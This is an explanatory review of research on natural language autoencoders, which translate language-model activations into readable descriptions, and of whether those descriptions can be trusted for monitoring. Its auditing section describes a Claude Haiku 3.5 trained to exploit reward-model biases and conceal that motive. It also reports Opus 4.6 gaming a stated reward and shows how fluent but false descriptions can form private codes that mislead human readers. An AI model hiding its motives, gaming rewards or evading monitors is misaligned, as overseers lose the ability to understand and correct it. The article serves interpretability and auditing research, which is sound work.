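The description affects the loss only through the copy that the decoder makes from it. Suppose the encoder always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the decoder swapped them back. The error would stay the same, but a reader would take every dog for a cat and every cat for a dog. Any autoencoder's code can be changed in this way, by an invertible map that the decoder undoes, without changing the copies. For this reason, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader who takes the words at face value will learn the truth, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

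A false detail can also survive because the decoder doesn't use it, so it only takes up space. The KL penalty doesn't prevent either problem, since a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the objection in philosophical terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct. A phone number similarly identifies a household without describing anyone in it.

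### What the descriptions revealed

Training nevertheless made the descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, and scores rose on all five for all three models. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

The descriptions also helped the team find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, so the team suspected the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

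In another test, the team edited the descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the decoder, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's real activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" as intended, but some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the decoder's output for the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

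The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model as before, it gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows a causal link but not what kind of state the edit changed. A representation of the instructions, or a mere tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. Their objection seems right. The behaviour was also fragile, since the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

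### An auditing test

Anthropic wants such descriptions mainly to find out why a model misbehaves. The team tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

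The auditor was another AI model, which could question the target and use tools. It won if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and without access to the target's training data. It won less than 3% of the time without the descriptions, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

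The auditor still failed in more than four out of five attempts, even though the team took the activations from a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When the team used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### False details

The descriptions often contain details that are plainly wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Such errors are usually related to the passage's subject. In the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

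Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two partial checks. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the copy more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for repeated themes and looks for other evidence before relying on them. Both checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with that text, but nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning so directly.

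### Starting from false descriptions

A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much depends on Claude's guesses. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and another from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. A language model then split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and checked each claim against the text it described.

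| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Readable words can therefore act as a private code. For example, the second autoencoder described a passage about exercise machines as coming from a book on designing exercise programmes. If the encoder consistently makes the same kind of mistake about the same kind of text, the decoder can learn what the mistake stands for, but the mistake misleads a human reader. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this, and it made the normal version's claims less plausible.

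Part of the explanation may be that the encoder learned to quote the last word of the text correctly, as Claude usually did even when it invented everything else. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still explained 0.67 of the variance. A few true words may therefore be responsible for most of the result. The false claims probably help the decoder too, because training quickly removes words that don't. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

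The experiment used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup. The figures for Opus 4.6 are much better, although different judges scored the two models. Yet the Opus 4.6 reconstructions explained less of the variance (0.61), which is another sign that reconstruction quality is a poor measure of whether the text is true.

### How common are private codes?

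Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for private codes in small artificial models, using template stories whose contents were fully known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, with the decoder relying on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a decoder that had not trained with the encoder, the reconstruction largely stopped depending on the false wording but still depended on the true claims, which indicates that the false wording was a convention between the original encoder and decoder.

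The evidence from larger models is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is evidence that the code doesn't depend on exact wording, but a code that used false statements could also survive translation. Denamganaï compared decoders on two of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside decoder did as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original sometimes did better, which suggests that its encoder and decoder share some private conventions.

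In the released Qwen version, the larger problem seems to be details that don't affect the copy. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time, and only about 2% of the changes had a noticeable effect. The test misses some claims that do matter, so 2% is a lower bound, but the decoder apparently relies mostly on the gist.

### Replications and attempted fixes

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked all four released autoencoders and found that 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. This may overstate the errors, since a true claim about the model's reasoning could count as unsupported. The descriptions still contained a lot of information. A language model that read only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least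 96% of the time.

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the reward, which can stay the same when a description adds true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of these, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), so the decoder's best single guess is no more accurate than it would be without the description.

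Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the decoder a noisy version of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy version is (0.6, 0.5), "horizontal" now helps, because it points to (1, 0) rather than (0, 1). The percentage of contradicted or unsupported claims fell, while the descriptions remained about as useful:

| Model | Released version | Standard training repeated | Flow-NLA |
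|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Most claims still lack support. A more direct remedy is to reward truth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a language model to check claims against the text. When they rewarded truth throughout training, the encoder learned to be vague. For a notice about Korean classes at Cornell, the standard version wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the version rewarded for truth referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement". Rewarding truth only in a short final phase of training made claims more accurate with little added vagueness.

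Dingeto instead changes the target model, training it so that simple linear probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial models, descriptions from new encoders then gave those facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. In a small pretrained language model, the descriptions gave the facts correctly less than half the time. Someone must also choose the facts in advance, which gives up the main advantage of an open-ended description.

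### Can a reader learn something new?

Descriptions that only repeated the input would be of little use. One test uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that its prompts never contain the secret words, so an encoder couldn't find them by copying the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave the encoder the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

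Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may shrink as models improve.

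Descriptions are much less reliable for telling a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested whether a language model could pick the only accurate summary of a conversation from several. On a scale from 0% (no better than with an unrelated description) to 100% (always right), the model scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma's, compared with at least 92% when it could read the conversation.

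Reading the conversation isn't enough to tell why a model gave its answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than agents that had only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different. But Denamganaï found a case where the information was there. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the natural language descriptions never mentioned the hint.
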